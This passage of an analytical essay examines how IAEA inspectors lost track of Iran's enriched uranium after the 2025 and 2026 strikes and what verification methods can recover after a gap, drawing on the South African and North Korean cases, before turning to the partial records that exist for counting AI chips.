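On the day the attack began, Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, wrote to Grossi that Iran would "adopt special measures to protect our nuclear equipment and materials". Grossi answered the same day that Iran must declare any transfer out of a safeguarded facility. Iran has not declared any transfers or explained what the special measures were. So the agency does not know whether the uranium is under the rubble, still in the tunnels where Iran stored it, or somewhere else. Some of it may no longer be recoverable, since the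 bombing could have burst cylinders and scattered their contents.

The agency knows Iran's opening stock of uranium fairly well, but the amount that could be missing also depends on how much Iran has produced since. Production since June 2025 should be small, because the agency concluded from satellite images that the bombing had badly damaged all three established enrichment plants. But that assumes Iran has no working centrifuges elsewhere, and the agency lost the means to check that in 2021.

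### Iran's July law and the Cairo agreement

For their safety, the agency moved its inspectors to a UN compound in Tehran when the strikes began and had withdrawn them all from Iran by the end of June. Iran agreed to this pause in inspections. But on 2 July, President Masoud Pezeshkian signed a law suspending cooperation until Iran's Supreme National Security Council decided that certain conditions had been met. Iran maintained that the law only gave the council the job of considering the agency's requests one by one. In a statement to the board that the IAEA (2025) published in September, Grossi replied that a national law could create obligations inside Iran but not for the IAEA.

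The IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025) describes how the two sides spent the summer arguing over terms. On 30 July the agency reminded Iran that its check of the high enriched uranium, which it aims to carry out every month, was already overdue. On 14 August Iran sent a draft of "a new Arrangement", under which the agency would have to request each inspection of an undamaged facility separately. Iran would report on the damaged facilities within a month of finalising the arrangement, and the two sides would then negotiate about cooperation. The agency replied the next day that the existing agreement already required the reports and the inspections, and that Iran could not suspend it under any circumstances. It offered to discuss how inspectors would work, including changes to meet Iran's security concerns, provided both sides' legal rights stayed the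 same.

Grossi and Araghchi signed an understanding in Cairo on 9 September. The agency treats such documents as confidential, so outsiders know its terms only from Grossi's general description and later reports. Iran agreed to report on the bombed facilities and their uranium "at the earliest possible time", with no fixed date. The agency would give advance notice of inspections at the other facilities, and technical staff would review the safeguards approach plant by plant. According to World Nuclear News' *Iran, IAEA agree to resume cooperation*, Iran would follow its new internal procedures, which left the Supreme National Security Council in charge of access. Araghchi warned that day that hostile steps against Iran would undo the progress, according to Press TV's *Iran, IAEA reach agreement on resuming cooperation* (2025).

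Such a step came within three weeks. Six Security Council resolutions from 2006 to 2010, which require Iran to stop enriching uranium, applied again from 28 September after France, Germany and the United Kingdom used the 2015 deal's snapback mechanism to restore them. Iran regards the resolutions as void.

The Cairo agreement still had some effect. In October and November inspectors visited the Bushehr nuclear power plant three times and carried out seven inspections at four undamaged facilities in Tehran. They did not enter any of the bombed facilities, and the IAEA had not received the promised report on them, according to the November edition of its *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2025). On 20 November the IAEA's Board of Governors passed a resolution demanding information and access. Iran told Grossi the same day that the Cairo agreement was "no longer valid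 and shall henceforth be regarded as terminated".

Even then, Iran let inspectors into several more undamaged facilities over the winter, the last of them on 14 and 15 February 2026. By the end of February, inspectors had visited every undamaged facility at least once, except for a power plant in the early stages of construction that held no nuclear material. This was the most access they had after June 2025, but it did not help them account for the missing uranium, because all the uranium of real concern had been at the bombed plants.

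### The Isfahan enrichment plant

Iran told the agency about the Isfahan plant on 12 June 2025, the day before the attack and the day the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards agreement. Iran wrote that it "intends to establish a new enrichment facility" at the site of its Nuclear Reactors Fuel Company. The wording could describe an empty hall or one ready for centrifuges. Iran agreed to an immediate visit, but the bombing prevented it.

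On 6 February 2026 the agency again asked for access to Iran's fourth declared enrichment plant. Iran answered that the plant had been "subjected to illegal military attacks" but did not say whether it had held nuclear material. On 18 February the agency offered to examine the plant's design documents wherever Iran chose, such as at the headquarters of Iran's atomic energy organisation in Tehran, and to visit the plant afterwards if possible. Iran had still not given access by the time of the IAEA's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2026), dated 27 February. At that point the agency did not know where the plant was, had not verified its design, and had only Iran's statement that it had been attacked.

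The agency's letter of 6 February also covered a tunnel complex at Isfahan, where Iran had stored uranium gas enriched up to 20% and up to 60%. Analysts had seen regular vehicle traffic around the entrance in commercial satellite images. The agency could not tell from the images what the vehicles were doing, which might have been repairing the tunnels, recovering cylinders or removing them. It asked to inspect the tunnels and verify the uranium inside, and Iran replied that the tunnels had also been attacked.

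### The 2026 war and the November report

Iran and the United States held indirect talks in Geneva on 17 and 26 February 2026, with Grossi present as an adviser on verification. They planned technical discussions in Vienna for the following week. On 28 February the United States and Israel attacked again, and the agency stopped its inspections in Iran for a second time.

The new strikes damaged the entrance buildings of the main enrichment plant at Natanz, severely damaged the heavy water plant at Khondab, and damaged a structure about 350 metres from the reactor at Bushehr. According to the IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (2026), inspectors returned to Bushehr from 1 to 3 June with Iran's cooperation but had no access anywhere else. In February the agency had written that it could not verify the size of the uranium stockpile "at the affected facilities". In June it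 dropped that phrase and wrote that it could not verify the size of Iran's uranium stockpile.

Iran and the United States had one brief chance of a settlement. Pezeshkian and Donald Trump signed a memorandum on 17 June that left the fate of the enriched uranium to a final agreement. One option was for Iran to dilute it on site under the agency's supervision. Trump declared the memorandum over on 8 July, and on 19 July an Iranian deputy foreign minister announced countermeasures, saying Washington had stopped carrying out its side. The agency repeatedly notified Iran of planned inspections at the Tehran research reactor and a neighbouring laboratory, both undamaged, but could not get into either. These events appear in Tabnak's Persian text of Grossi's November report, *متن گزارش «رافائل گروسی» به شورای حکام و شورای امنیت* (2026).

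In that report, dated 13 November, Grossi wrote that the agency was "not able to conclude that there has been no diversion of declared nuclear material". The agency did not accuse Iran of diverting anything, as the Iranian news site Tabnak pointed out. But since diversion includes removal for purposes unknown, the agency could not rule it out without finding the material. Grossi had warned Iran in January that the agency would be unable to reach its usual conclusion without reports and access.

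The IAEA has written that it cannot restore its record of Iran's centrifuges and ore. But it writes that it urgently needs to re-establish the current status of the uranium stock from Iran's reports and its own checks, which implies that it still thinks it can.

### What the Board of Governors decided

Press accounts differ on when the IAEA's board found Iran in non-compliance, and on what grounds. The board, made up of 35 member states, is the agency's decision-making body, and its resolutions are the authoritative record.

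| Date | Resolution | For, against, abstaining | What the board did |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 June 2025 | GOV/2025/38 | 19, 3, 11 | Found Iran in non-compliance over undeclared nuclear material and activities, and found that the agency could not verify non-diversion |
| 20 November 2025 | GOV/2025/71 | 19, 3, 12 | Demanded information and access, and asked for quarterly reports on Iran's uranium and centrifuges |
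| 10 June 2026 | GOV/2026/40 | 21, 3, 10 | Recalled the 2025 finding and regretted that Iran had not remedied its non-compliance |
| 9 September 2026 | GOV/2026/61 | 23, 3, 8 | Asked Grossi to report the matter to the Security Council |

The finding of non-compliance therefore came a day before the first bombs fell. It concerned Iran's failure since 2019 to explain signs of nuclear material at places it had never declared. This is a question of completeness, unrelated to the uranium that inspectors lost track of afterwards. Al-Monitor (2026) reported this correctly, but Arms Control Association's *IAEA Reports Iran to UN Security Council* (2026) wrongly dates the finding to June 2026 and attributes it to Iran's refusal to let inspectors into the bombed plants.

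In *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement* (June 2026), the IAEA's board regretted Iran's failure to remedy its non-compliance, "including its failure to provide the IAEA with requested information and access". The board treated the lockout of inspectors as a continuation of the earlier non-compliance and made no new finding.

The statement that the agency cannot verify non-diversion is ambiguous in the same way. The board first made it in June 2025, when the agency still had access to the declared stock and was worried about undeclared material. When the board repeated the statement a year later, it was also referring to a large stock that inspectors had once verified and could no longer find.

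The IAEA's statute requires the board to report non-compliance to the Security Council. The board put this off in June, September and November 2025 to give Iran time, according to the UK government's *NPT Safeguards Agreement with Iran* (2026), and reported Iran only in September 2026, fifteen months after finding it non-compliant. Russia and China voted against the resolution, and both can veto Security Council action, so the referral is unlikely to lead to much.

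Iran disputes all of these resolutions. Its mission in Vienna called them flawed and beyond the board's powers, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Slams IAEA Board’s Flawed Resolutions*. In October 2026 Iran sent the agency a note making its case. Grossi replied that the 2025 and 2026 resolutions concerned possible undeclared material that the agency had identified since 2020 and Iran had not explained, and that they did not reopen the file on past weapons research that the agency had reported on in 2015.

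### Iran's reasons, and the replies

Iran argues, on several grounds, that it cannot carry out safeguards normally in present conditions. It does not claim to have withdrawn from them.

Iran's most practical ground for refusing access is danger at the bombed sites. Its ambassador to the agency, Reza Najafi, told the board in September 2026 that "granting safe access to such facilities is materially impossible". The hazards are real. Rauf lists unexploded bombs as well as chemical and radiological contamination from scattered UF6. According to ABNA's *War of Statements at IAEA Meeting*, the United States, Britain, France and Germany answered at the November board that, by Grossi's own account, no technical reason now prevented access. The sites could be hazardous and Grossi could still be right if inspectors could go in carefully and in stages. But the danger cannot explain why Iran has sent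 no written report on the uranium, why it did not take up the offer to show the Isfahan plant's design papers in an office in Tehran, or why it has refused to let inspectors into the undamaged research reactor.

The threat of renewed attack is a stronger justification. Iran has argued that its safeguards agreement has no provisions for wartime. In February 2026 it wrote that aggression and continuing threats had made normal safeguards "legally untenable and materially impracticable", and that removing the threats would create the conditions for more cooperation. Grossi replied the next day that Iran's duty to cooperate could not depend on the removal of "perceived threats". The United States and Israel attacked less than four weeks later, so the word "perceived" appears to have understated the danger.

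Iran's legal argument is still weaker than its factual one. The agreement provides for roughly this kind of emergency by requiring a special report "without delay" about any unusual incident that might have led to the loss of nuclear material, and the bombing of seven plants that held uranium surely counts. A state could cite war as a reason to postpone visits, but war is a much less convincing reason for sending nothing for seventeen months.

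In November Iran, China and Russia expanded the demand. They wanted an end to the attacks, the removal of all threats, and "credible assurances that neither such attacks nor threats thereof will recur", according to Al-Manar's *Iran, China, Russia Tie IAEA Verification to End of ‘Unprovoked Aggression’*. The agency cannot give such assurances because it does not control the United States or Israel. If it accepted them as a condition for inspections, other states could suspend inspections whenever an enemy threatened them.

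The third ground is that inspections help the attackers choose their targets. Iran insists that the United States can see what inspectors learn and that nothing guarantees the information will not be used for new strikes, according to ABNA. It also points out that both rounds of attacks followed critical findings by the agency. No evidence has emerged that inspectors passed on targeting information, but one incident gives the suspicion some basis. After an inspection at Fordow in May 2025, inspectors took to Vienna some pages describing the plant's interior that they should have left on site. The agency returned the pages, expressed its regret, and maintained that they held nothing that compromised the plant's security. Iran barred the two inspectors involved, which the agency called unjustified.

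In November 2026 the US State Department added to the suspicion by offering a reward of up to $20 million for information about Iran's nuclear work. The Business Times reported Iran's complaint that the reward might tempt the agency's monitors to spy for Washington. Grossi wrote back that his inspectors would try to protect confidential information. But information could also reach Washington through the agency's reports to its board, which includes the United States. In a November 2025 resolution, the board asked Grossi to give it "the locations, quantities, chemical forms, and enrichment levels" of Iran's uranium. If Iran gave inspectors a full and honest account of which cylinders had survived and where they were, that account would go into a report to the governments that had tried to destroy them.

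In October 2026, Grossi told the Security Council that revisiting the Cairo agreement could help with the practical problems at the bombed sites, and he urged Iran to consider gradual measures that would let inspectors return. Iran has allowed every inspection the agency scheduled at Bushehr in 2026 but has ruled out a return to regular monitoring "under the present circumstances".

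## What inspectors can rebuild after access returns

What inspectors can rebuild after a gap depends mostly on whether the unmonitored activity left something they can still measure. If Iran let them back into the bombed plants, they could weigh whatever uranium it showed them, but they could not count centrifuges it had made and moved elsewhere since 2021.

Inspectors resolve a doubt when they find the missing material, or find evidence that a cheating state could hardly have faked. They bound a doubt when they can't establish what happened but can show that no more than a certain amount could have gone missing. If they can do neither, governments may agree to accept the doubt, usually because they want something else from the state. Official statements can sound much the same in all three cases.

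### Uranium and centrifuges

Inspectors begin a recount by counting and weighing the containers and measuring the share of U-235 in their contents. This works after a gap of any length because U-235 has a half-life of about 700 million years. A cylinder that nobody has touched since June 2025 would give the same reading today.

In Iran's case the agency can also compare the readings with its records from late May and early June 2025, which, according to Rauf, include an accurate count of tagged storage cylinders, sorted by quantity and enrichment level. If Iran presented a cylinder and its contents matched the old record, it would hardly matter where the cylinder had been in the meantime. Iran could in theory have drawn off the original uranium and refilled the cylinder with uranium it had enriched secretly, but it would have needed a secret enrichment plant to do so.

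Uranium from burst cylinders would be harder to account for. Rauf proposes that agency teams help Iran recover and catalogue it and separate it by composition and enrichment. Uranium mixed with broken concrete resembles stored waste, for which the IAEA expects a measurement uncertainty of 25%. If 100 kg of the 60% uranium ended up in rubble and inspectors could measure it only to within 25%, the uncertainty would be 25 kg of uranium containing 15 kg of U-235, or more than half a significant quantity. The measurement would put a fairly useful limit on how much could be missing, but it would not rule out that some was.

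Centrifuge production is harder to reconstruct than uranium enrichment. All the uranium that enters an enrichment plant leaves as product or tails (depleted uranium) or stays in the equipment, so inspectors can use the tails to estimate how much product the plant made. They can't do the same for a rotor workshop, because it uses metal or carbon fibre, which are also ordinary industrial materials, and throws away scrap and failed parts. Once the finished rotors are gone, the workshop looks much the same whether it made 500 or 5,000.

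Inspectors could count the centrifuges Iran presented and look for missing serial numbers, but the manufacturer chose those numbers, so an unbroken sequence wouldn't prove that Iran had presented every machine. They could also estimate the most centrifuges the workshop could have made from its production equipment and carbon fibre purchases, though after several years that limit would probably be very loose. The bombing has made the accounting harder, since wrecked centrifuges are hard to count and even an honest Iran may not know how many of its roughly 20,000 installed centrifuges were beyond repair.

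### Reading the past from records and residues

To reconstruct past production, inspectors usually start with the operator's records, such as production logs, transfer receipts and electricity use. Falsifying fifteen years of logs so that they agree with each other, with the electricity consumed and with the material still in store is much harder than writing one false document. Such an audit mainly tests whether the state's declaration is correct, but it can also expose production that the state left out.

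Even honest records leave a lot unexplained. In *Nuclear Weapons Materials Gone Missing* (2014), edited by Sokolski, Charles Ferguson writes that the United States cannot account for almost six tonnes of its own plutonium, highly enriched uranium and uranium-233. American officials mostly blame poor measurements, material stuck in pipes and filters, and clerical errors. The US stock of highly enriched uranium alone was about 740 tonnes in 1996, so the missing material is less than 1% of what the country handled, but it is enough for several hundred bombs.

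Environmental sampling tests whether a state's declaration is complete. Inspectors wipe surfaces with cloths and send the cloths to a laboratory, where mass spectrometers can identify the enrichment level of a particle smaller than a speck of dust. The analysis takes days or weeks, according to an article from The Conversation republished by Georgia Tech. The method can prove that a certain kind of uranium was once in a room, which is useful if the state has denied it. It can't show how much was there or where it went. It may be the best evidence left if the state has cleared the site before inspectors arrive, as Syria did after Israel bombed a suspected reactor there in 2007.

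Inspectors can estimate past production from physical evidence at the plants. The longer a fuel rod stays in a reactor, the more plutonium and fission products it contains, so inspectors who know where each rod sat can check a sample of rods against the declared history. In reactors that use graphite to slow neutrons, the neutrons also alter traces of other elements in the graphite, so inspectors can estimate how much plutonium the reactor has made in its lifetime even if the fuel is gone. Researchers who tried this on a closed British reactor reported an error of a few percent. At enrichment plants, the equivalent evidence is the tails (the depleted uranium left over), and the accuracy of the estimate depends on how well the tails were measured.

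Procurement records, such as orders and shipping papers, can show that a state bought equipment it never declared. These records and interviews also help inspectors decide where to look, but both depend heavily on what suppliers and staff are willing to reveal. In Libya, Western intelligence agencies had a good view of purchases from the smuggling network of the Pakistani scientist A. Q. Khan, but they were surprised to find drawings and instructions for a nuclear explosive device, according to Kelley (2023) in *Verifying Nuclear Disarmament*. Kelley took part in the weapons inspections in South Africa, Iraq and Libya.

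| Method | What it can recover | What it mainly tests | Published or expected error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recount and assay | The stock the state presents | Correctness | 0.2% at an enrichment plant, 25% for stored waste |
| Audit of an enrichment plant's records and tails | Past production and losses | Correctness, and completeness of output | About 35% in South Africa, with poorly measured tails |
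| Environmental sampling | Which materials were at a place | Completeness | Gives no quantity |
| Study of reactor fuel or graphite | Past plutonium production | Completeness | A few percent, for graphite |
| Procurement records | Equipment and material bought | Completeness | No general figure |
| Interviews | Dates, purposes and places to look | Completeness | No general figure |

If the state cooperates, these methods can work quickly even after a long absence. Inspectors left Iraq in 1998. When Iraq opened up shortly before the United States invaded in 2003, the agency thoroughly documented that Iraq had no nuclear programme, according to Kelley.

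### South Africa's missing uranium-235

South Africa built nuclear weapons, gave them up and then let inspectors examine the programme's history. According to VERTIC (2021), a British organisation that works on verification, this is the only practical experience of trying to verify how much material an enrichment programme had made outside international safeguards.

South Africa had six finished bombs and part of a seventh when it decided in November 1989 to end its weapons program. Each used about 55 kg of highly enriched uranium. Workers melted the uranium down, and the last of it went back from the state arms company, Armscor, to the Atomic Energy Corporation on 6 September 1991. South Africa's safeguards agreement entered into force ten days later. The government told the IAEA nothing about the bombs. Demetrius Perricos, one of the inspectors, recalls in a transcript from PNNL, a US national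 laboratory, that South Africa put the ingots in a safe and presented them as its initial inventory.

Von Baeckmann and Dillon, who worked on the case, write that checking the correctness of that inventory took several months and used long-established methods. To check that it was complete, the inspectors had to work out whether South Africa's two enrichment plants had made more than the country declared. South Africa first offered the operating records of the older pilot plant, which had made the uranium for its bombs. The inspectors asked for more and got accounting records for both plants, electricity data from 1980 onwards and past figures for material unaccounted for. Safeguards agreements require a state to keep records for only five years, but many of the records South Africa supplied went back to the mid-1970s and "fortunately, had not been destroyed", according to the IAEA's *South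 Africa's Nuclear Capabilities* (1992).

The inspectors then calculated a balance of U-235 for each plant:

U-235 in the product = U-235 in the feed − U-235 in the tails − losses

Neither plant's material accounts balanced. The operators had measured their enriched uranium carefully but had no formal programme for measuring the depleted uranium, or tails, which they considered almost worthless. Most of the U-235 was in the tails. Each cylinder contained little, but the plant had produced about 370,000 kg of depleted uranium. An error of 0.01 percentage points in the estimated U-235 content of that stock shifts the balance by 37 kg of U-235, or one and a half significant quantities.

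Jodi Lieberman, in the book that Sokolski edited, reports that the Atomic Energy Corporation put the uncertainty of its tails assay at 15.6% (one standard deviation), which became about 35% in the calculated output of highly enriched uranium. The error more than doubles because the tails held more than twice as much U-235 as the product. Cochran (1993), in *High-Enriched Uranium Production for South African Nuclear Weapons*, estimated that South Africa had 731 ± 24 kg of roughly 90% enriched uranium. An uncertainty of 35% on that amount would be about 250 kg, enough for four to five South African bombs.

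In September 1992 the agency reported these discrepancies and said it had found no evidence that South Africa's inventory or list of facilities was incomplete. The inspectors had visited Vastrap, an air force range in the Kalahari Desert, and found no evidence of nuclear testing there. At the Pelindaba nuclear centre they had visited Building 5000, which their hosts described as an abandoned facility for reactor experiments.

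On 24 March 1993, President F. W. de Klerk announced that South Africa had once had nuclear weapons. Two shafts at Vastrap had been dug for nuclear tests. The 1992 finding was right, since South Africa had never used the shafts, but inspectors had visited the site without learning what it was for. According to Lieberman, South Africa had built nuclear weapons at the Building 5000 complex and had instructed Atomic Energy Corporation staff to lie to inspectors about undeclared facilities. Inspectors had taken environmental samples at both places, but sampling can't detect a test that never happened, and the false explanations remained in place until the government decided to abandon them.

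### How the agency settled the South African account

After the announcement, the agency re-examined the records with nuclear weapons experts on its team. The IAEA's *The Denuclearization of Africa* (1993) describes two checks on the pilot plant. The team reviewed periods when the plant was running or shut down, and the explanations it received greatly reduced the discrepancy. It also used thousands of operating records to estimate the most highly enriched uranium the plant could have made, allowing for chemical losses peculiar to its process. In both cases the agency found it "reasonable to conclude" that the figures were consistent with South Africa's declaration.

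An audit of transfers between the Atomic Energy Corporation and Armscor found that all the highly enriched uranium had come back. There were no transfer records for the natural and depleted uranium in the weapons programme, because both organisations had regarded it as ordinary metal. The newer plant, which made low enriched uranium for power reactors, still had an unexplained discrepancy, and the agency had given it lower priority.

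In my categories above, this was a bound, although the agency did not publish how tight it was. Lieberman objects that the inspectors reached their conclusion without a complete mass balance. South Africa weighed and assayed roughly 600 cylinders of tails only after managers in the agency's safeguards department complained, and the work took several years. Cochran's 1993 estimate left an inventory difference equivalent to about two bombs. The pilot plant could have produced about 1,000 kg if it had made only weapons material. It also made reactor fuel, so the 269 kg above the stock on hand is an upper limit, and the likely figure is much lower.

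American officials disagreed about what the discrepancy meant. The CIA questioned whether South Africa had declared everything. The State Department's intelligence bureau replied that the South Africans had reportedly kept poor records, and that much of the information was consistent with either an honest declaration or cheating. Lieberman wonders whether the poor records were part of a ruse. That seems unlikely to me, because the operators kept accounts mainly for financial control and had little reason to measure a worthless by-product. But an accounting discrepancy alone can't show whether the cause was carelessness or theft. The agency's two checks were also less independent than they look, because they relied largely on records from the organisation it was checking.

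Inspectors could not recover some evidence because South Africa had destroyed it. De Klerk ordered the destruction of the weapons documents on 17 March 1993, and it was complete on 23 March, the day before his announcement. Lieberman puts the number of documents at more than 12,000. The government wanted to keep bomb designs from spreading, and the agency shared that concern. The agency's team recommended that South Africa keep the remaining archive records for three months, in case of further questions, and then destroy them too. Kelley's first lesson from the three countries is not to destroy evidence before a thorough analysis is possible. In disarmament, that lesson conflicts with preventing the spread of weapons, because others may learn to build them from the papers that best prove what a state did.

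South Africa also never showed the inspectors the shipping documents for the natural, depleted and low enriched uranium it had imported outside safeguards, because it wanted to protect its suppliers. The inspectors analysed samples instead and found no evidence that the imported low enriched uranium had gone into the enrichment plants.

### The broader conclusion

In its report for 2010, the agency first drew its broader conclusion for South Africa, that all the country's nuclear material remained in peaceful activities. Abdul Samad Minty, South Africa's governor at the agency, told the board in November 2011 that this had taken "nearly 18 years" (*Statement by Ambassador Abdul Samad Minty*). The printed version of Olli Heinonen's history of the case dates the conclusion to 2011, but the version in the Belfer Center's *Verifying the Dismantlement of South Africa's Nuclear Weapons Program*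 (2014) agrees with Minty.

The 18 years sometimes quoted as the time it takes to verify a former weapons state include the nine between de Klerk's announcement and September 2002, when South Africa adopted an additional protocol. The agency can draw the broader conclusion only for states with such a protocol, and for most of those nine years the conclusion did not exist. The checks on the highly enriched uranium had largely satisfied the agency by September 1993. South Africa's experience suggests that a cooperative state can settle the main question in about two years, and that formal assurance about the whole country takes much longer.

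According to the IAEA's *Drawing safeguards conclusions*, the agency has to finish its evaluations, address any anomalies and find "no indication" of diversion or undeclared activity before it can draw the conclusion. "No indication" is weaker than proof, and a state could meet that standard even if some old production remained undetected within the measurement error.

The broader conclusion covers one year at a time, and a state can lose it. The IAEA's *Safeguards Implementation Report for 2019* (2020) records that the agency could not repeat the conclusion for one state that had previously received it. Nuclear Engineering International's *Safeguards strengthened across 190 states in 2024* reports that the agency drew the conclusion that year for 75 of the 137 states with both agreements in force. Most of the others received the narrower finding that their declared material remained in peaceful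 use. Lacking the broader conclusion is therefore common and doesn't imply that a state is under suspicion.

### North Korea's plutonium

North Korea is the harder case because it began by cooperating and then stopped. Perricos says it was the first country where the agency investigated whether a declaration was complete. In its 1992 declaration, North Korea reported separating about 90 g of plutonium in a single operation in 1990, far less than a bomb requires.

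Inspectors took swipes and waste samples at the plant where North Korea had separated plutonium. Plutonium-241 decays into americium-241 with a half-life of about 14 years, and chemical separation removes the americium that has already built up. The amount of americium in a particle therefore indicates when the plutonium was separated. The inspectors found several separation dates between 1989 and 1991, and the composition of the waste did not match the plutonium that North Korea had shown them.

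The sampling proved that the declaration was incomplete, but it couldn't show by how much. North Korea had shut its reactor at Yongbyon for a couple of months in 1989, when it could have removed much of the fuel. It said it had replaced only a few damaged rods. Outside estimates of the plutonium it might have separated ranged from less than 10 kg to more than 20 kg, or roughly one to three significant quantities. US intelligence assessed that the plutonium was enough for one or possibly two bombs.

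The agency had two ways of narrowing this down. One was to examine places where it suspected North Korea had stored waste from the separation. In February 1993 it demanded a special inspection, meaning access beyond the routine visits to declared sites. North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the Non-Proliferation Treaty, though it suspended its withdrawal that June. Kelley finds only two attempts at special inspections, this one and one in Romania in 1992, and argues that the agency has in practice forfeited the right to demand them by not using it.

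The agency's other chance was the fuel in the reactor, roughly 8,000 rods. Rods from a given part of the core would have absorbed more neutrons if they had been there since the reactor started in 1986 than if North Korea had replaced them in 1989. The agency wanted to choose a few hundred rods from known positions and keep them for measurement. In May and June 1994, North Korea quickly removed all the rods and mixed them up, so that nobody could match a rod to its position. Hans Blix, the agency's director general, told the Security Council that it could no longer establish whether North Korea had diverted plutonium in earlier years.

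Inspectors could still count the rods, but North Korea had destroyed their order, and nobody had a copy of that information. Inspectors might still have estimated the reactor's lifetime output from its graphite, but they would have needed samples from inside the core, and North Korea never allowed them to take any.

Governments then accepted the doubt. Under an agreement of October 1994, North Korea froze the reactor under the agency's monitoring, and the United States promised to arrange two new power reactors. North Korea did not have to settle the question of its past plutonium until much of the construction was done. *Detect, Dismantle, and Disarm* argues that negotiations with states that refuse access inherently give those states more power, because the agency and the main governments are reluctant to abandon an effort that might succeed. I think the bargain was defensible. It put the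 8,000 rods, which held perhaps 25 to 30 kg of plutonium, under seal for eight years, in exchange for postponing an argument over a smaller amount.

Monitoring lasted until December 2002, when North Korea expelled the inspectors. North Korea left the treaty the next month and said it had begun separating plutonium from the rods. Inspectors returned in 2007. In 2008 North Korea gave the United States about 18,000 pages of operating records, but it would not agree in writing to let inspectors take samples, the method they had used to catch it in 1992. It expelled the inspectors again in April 2009.

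Since then, outsiders have depended on satellite images, seismic readings, and gases such as xenon that escape from nuclear tests. For 2010, the IAEA drew no conclusion about North Korea, not even about declared material. By then North Korea had tested two bombs and had far more plutonium than anyone had suspected in 1992. The original doubt was never resolved, but it no longer mattered much because the new production was several times larger.

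### Closing Iran's file in 2015

The doubts about Iran's past concerned weapons research, much of which leaves no nuclear material to measure. In 2011 the agency set out evidence, some of it from other governments, that Iran had worked on designing a bomb. Minty complained to the board that one or two member states had supplied some of the key allegations, and warned against "premature conclusions". Iran called the allegations false.

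During the negotiations for the 2015 nuclear deal, Iran agreed to answer the IAEA's questions by a deadline, and the agency was to report by the end of the year. *The Safeguards Implementation Report for 2015* (IAEA, 2016) lists the agency's final assessment among the year's main developments. The agency concluded that Iran had run a coordinated effort relevant to developing a nuclear explosive before the end of 2003, that some activities had continued afterwards, and that there were no credible signs of any after 2009. It also concluded that the work had not gone beyond feasibility and scientific studies and acquiring some relevant skills.

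That answered some of the agency's questions, but several of Iran's explanations did not fit the agency's evidence. The best known concerned a building at the Parchin military site, where the agency suspected Iran had run tests with high explosives. Iran had rebuilt and cleared parts of the site since 2012, and the agency reported that this had seriously undermined its ability to verify what had happened there. Samples from the building contained only a couple of particles of processed uranium, too few to establish anything.

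The board closed the item on 15 December 2015. South Africa supported the call for states to cooperate with the agency but wanted the text to recognise the right to peaceful nuclear energy more fully, according to the South African Government's *International Relations on Iran's Nuclear Programme*. The deal could not have gone ahead while the item was open, so the board had a strong reason to accept an incomplete account.

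The case for leaving questions about Iran's past weapons research unresolved was that the work was old, a full confession was unlikely, and the deal would give inspectors much better access to what Iran did next. Critics answered that inspectors who don't know which people, equipment and material took part in the old programme can't tell whether any of it has come back into use. Both sides had a point. The agency gained some years of unusually close monitoring but gave up much of its leverage for getting the old questions answered.

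Some of those questions came up again within five years. According to Rauf, inspectors took samples in 2019 and 2020 at places Iran had never declared, and found traces of nuclear material and contaminated equipment from activities Iran had abandoned in the early 2000s. They assessed that in late 2003 and early 2004 Iran might have moved the equipment, including small uranium hexafluoride cylinders that were heavily contaminated and possibly full, to an unknown location. The agency judged Iran's explanations not technically credible.

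Grossi still treats the 2015 file as closed, because the new questions are about nuclear material, which is what the safeguards agreement covers. But the samples concern the same period, and if inspectors had been able to trace the equipment in 2015, they might have asked about the cylinders then. The board had agreed to leave the doubts about Iran's past unresolved, but in June 2025 it found Iran in non-compliance partly over material from those years.

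## What a gap would do to a count of AI chips

Inspectors had verified most of Iran's sensitive uranium shortly before the first bombs fell, so they know what they are looking for. By contrast, no country has a verified initial count of its AI chips. Chipmakers, governments and researchers hold only partial records of where the chips are. If a monitoring agreement started from those records and then lapsed for a year, returning inspectors could recover only the incomplete record they had before the lapse.

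### The records that exist in late 2026

Nvidia, the American company that dominates sales of advanced AI chips, knows what it shipped to its direct customers, but outsiders have to estimate the numbers. Epoch AI's *Methodology* describes how the research group infers sales of each model from that model's share of Nvidia's revenue. The group has to count the H100, Nvidia's leading AI chip from late 2022, together with the similar H200 because Nvidia doesn't report them separately.

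Chips differ in computing power, so Epoch AI counts them in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that could do the same amount of calculation. In April 2026 the group found that it had not properly subtracted Oracle's chips from a catch-all category. The correction lowered its estimate of the world total by about 1 million H100-equivalents, or around 5%, according to Epoch AI's *Changelog*.

Nvidia also offers software, Fleet Intelligence, that can check where its chips are. On 30 November 2026 it announced that foreign "neoclouds", companies that specialise in renting out AI computing, would have to install it. The software covers more than 100,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the type of chip Nvidia sells for AI, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. Nvidia told Tom's Hardware, for *Illegal Nvidia Blackwell Ultra B300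 GPUs found inside state-owned China Telecom's network*, that there are "tens of millions of GPUs in service" in approved countries. Some of those may be too weak for an AI agreement to count, but the software clearly covers only a small fraction of the stock.

Nvidia's Fleet Intelligence program runs on the customer's own servers and sends readings to Nvidia. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), it can confirm a chip's identity cryptographically only for the two newest generations. Nvidia has not given a start date for requiring foreign neoclouds to use the program or explained how audits will establish where the chips are.

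Governments mostly record what they have permitted. A US rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires a licence if a supplier knows that a data center anywhere will provide more than a set amount of computing to companies based in China and certain other countries. The limit equals about 750 H100s, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). The rule also requires licences for shipments to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Recipients with headquarters in the United States are exempt, subject to monthly reports, as Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026) explains. Exporters should keep records of whom a foreign data center serves and who owns those customers, according to the National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026). A licence shows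 that the government allowed a shipment, but not whether the chips are still there a year later.

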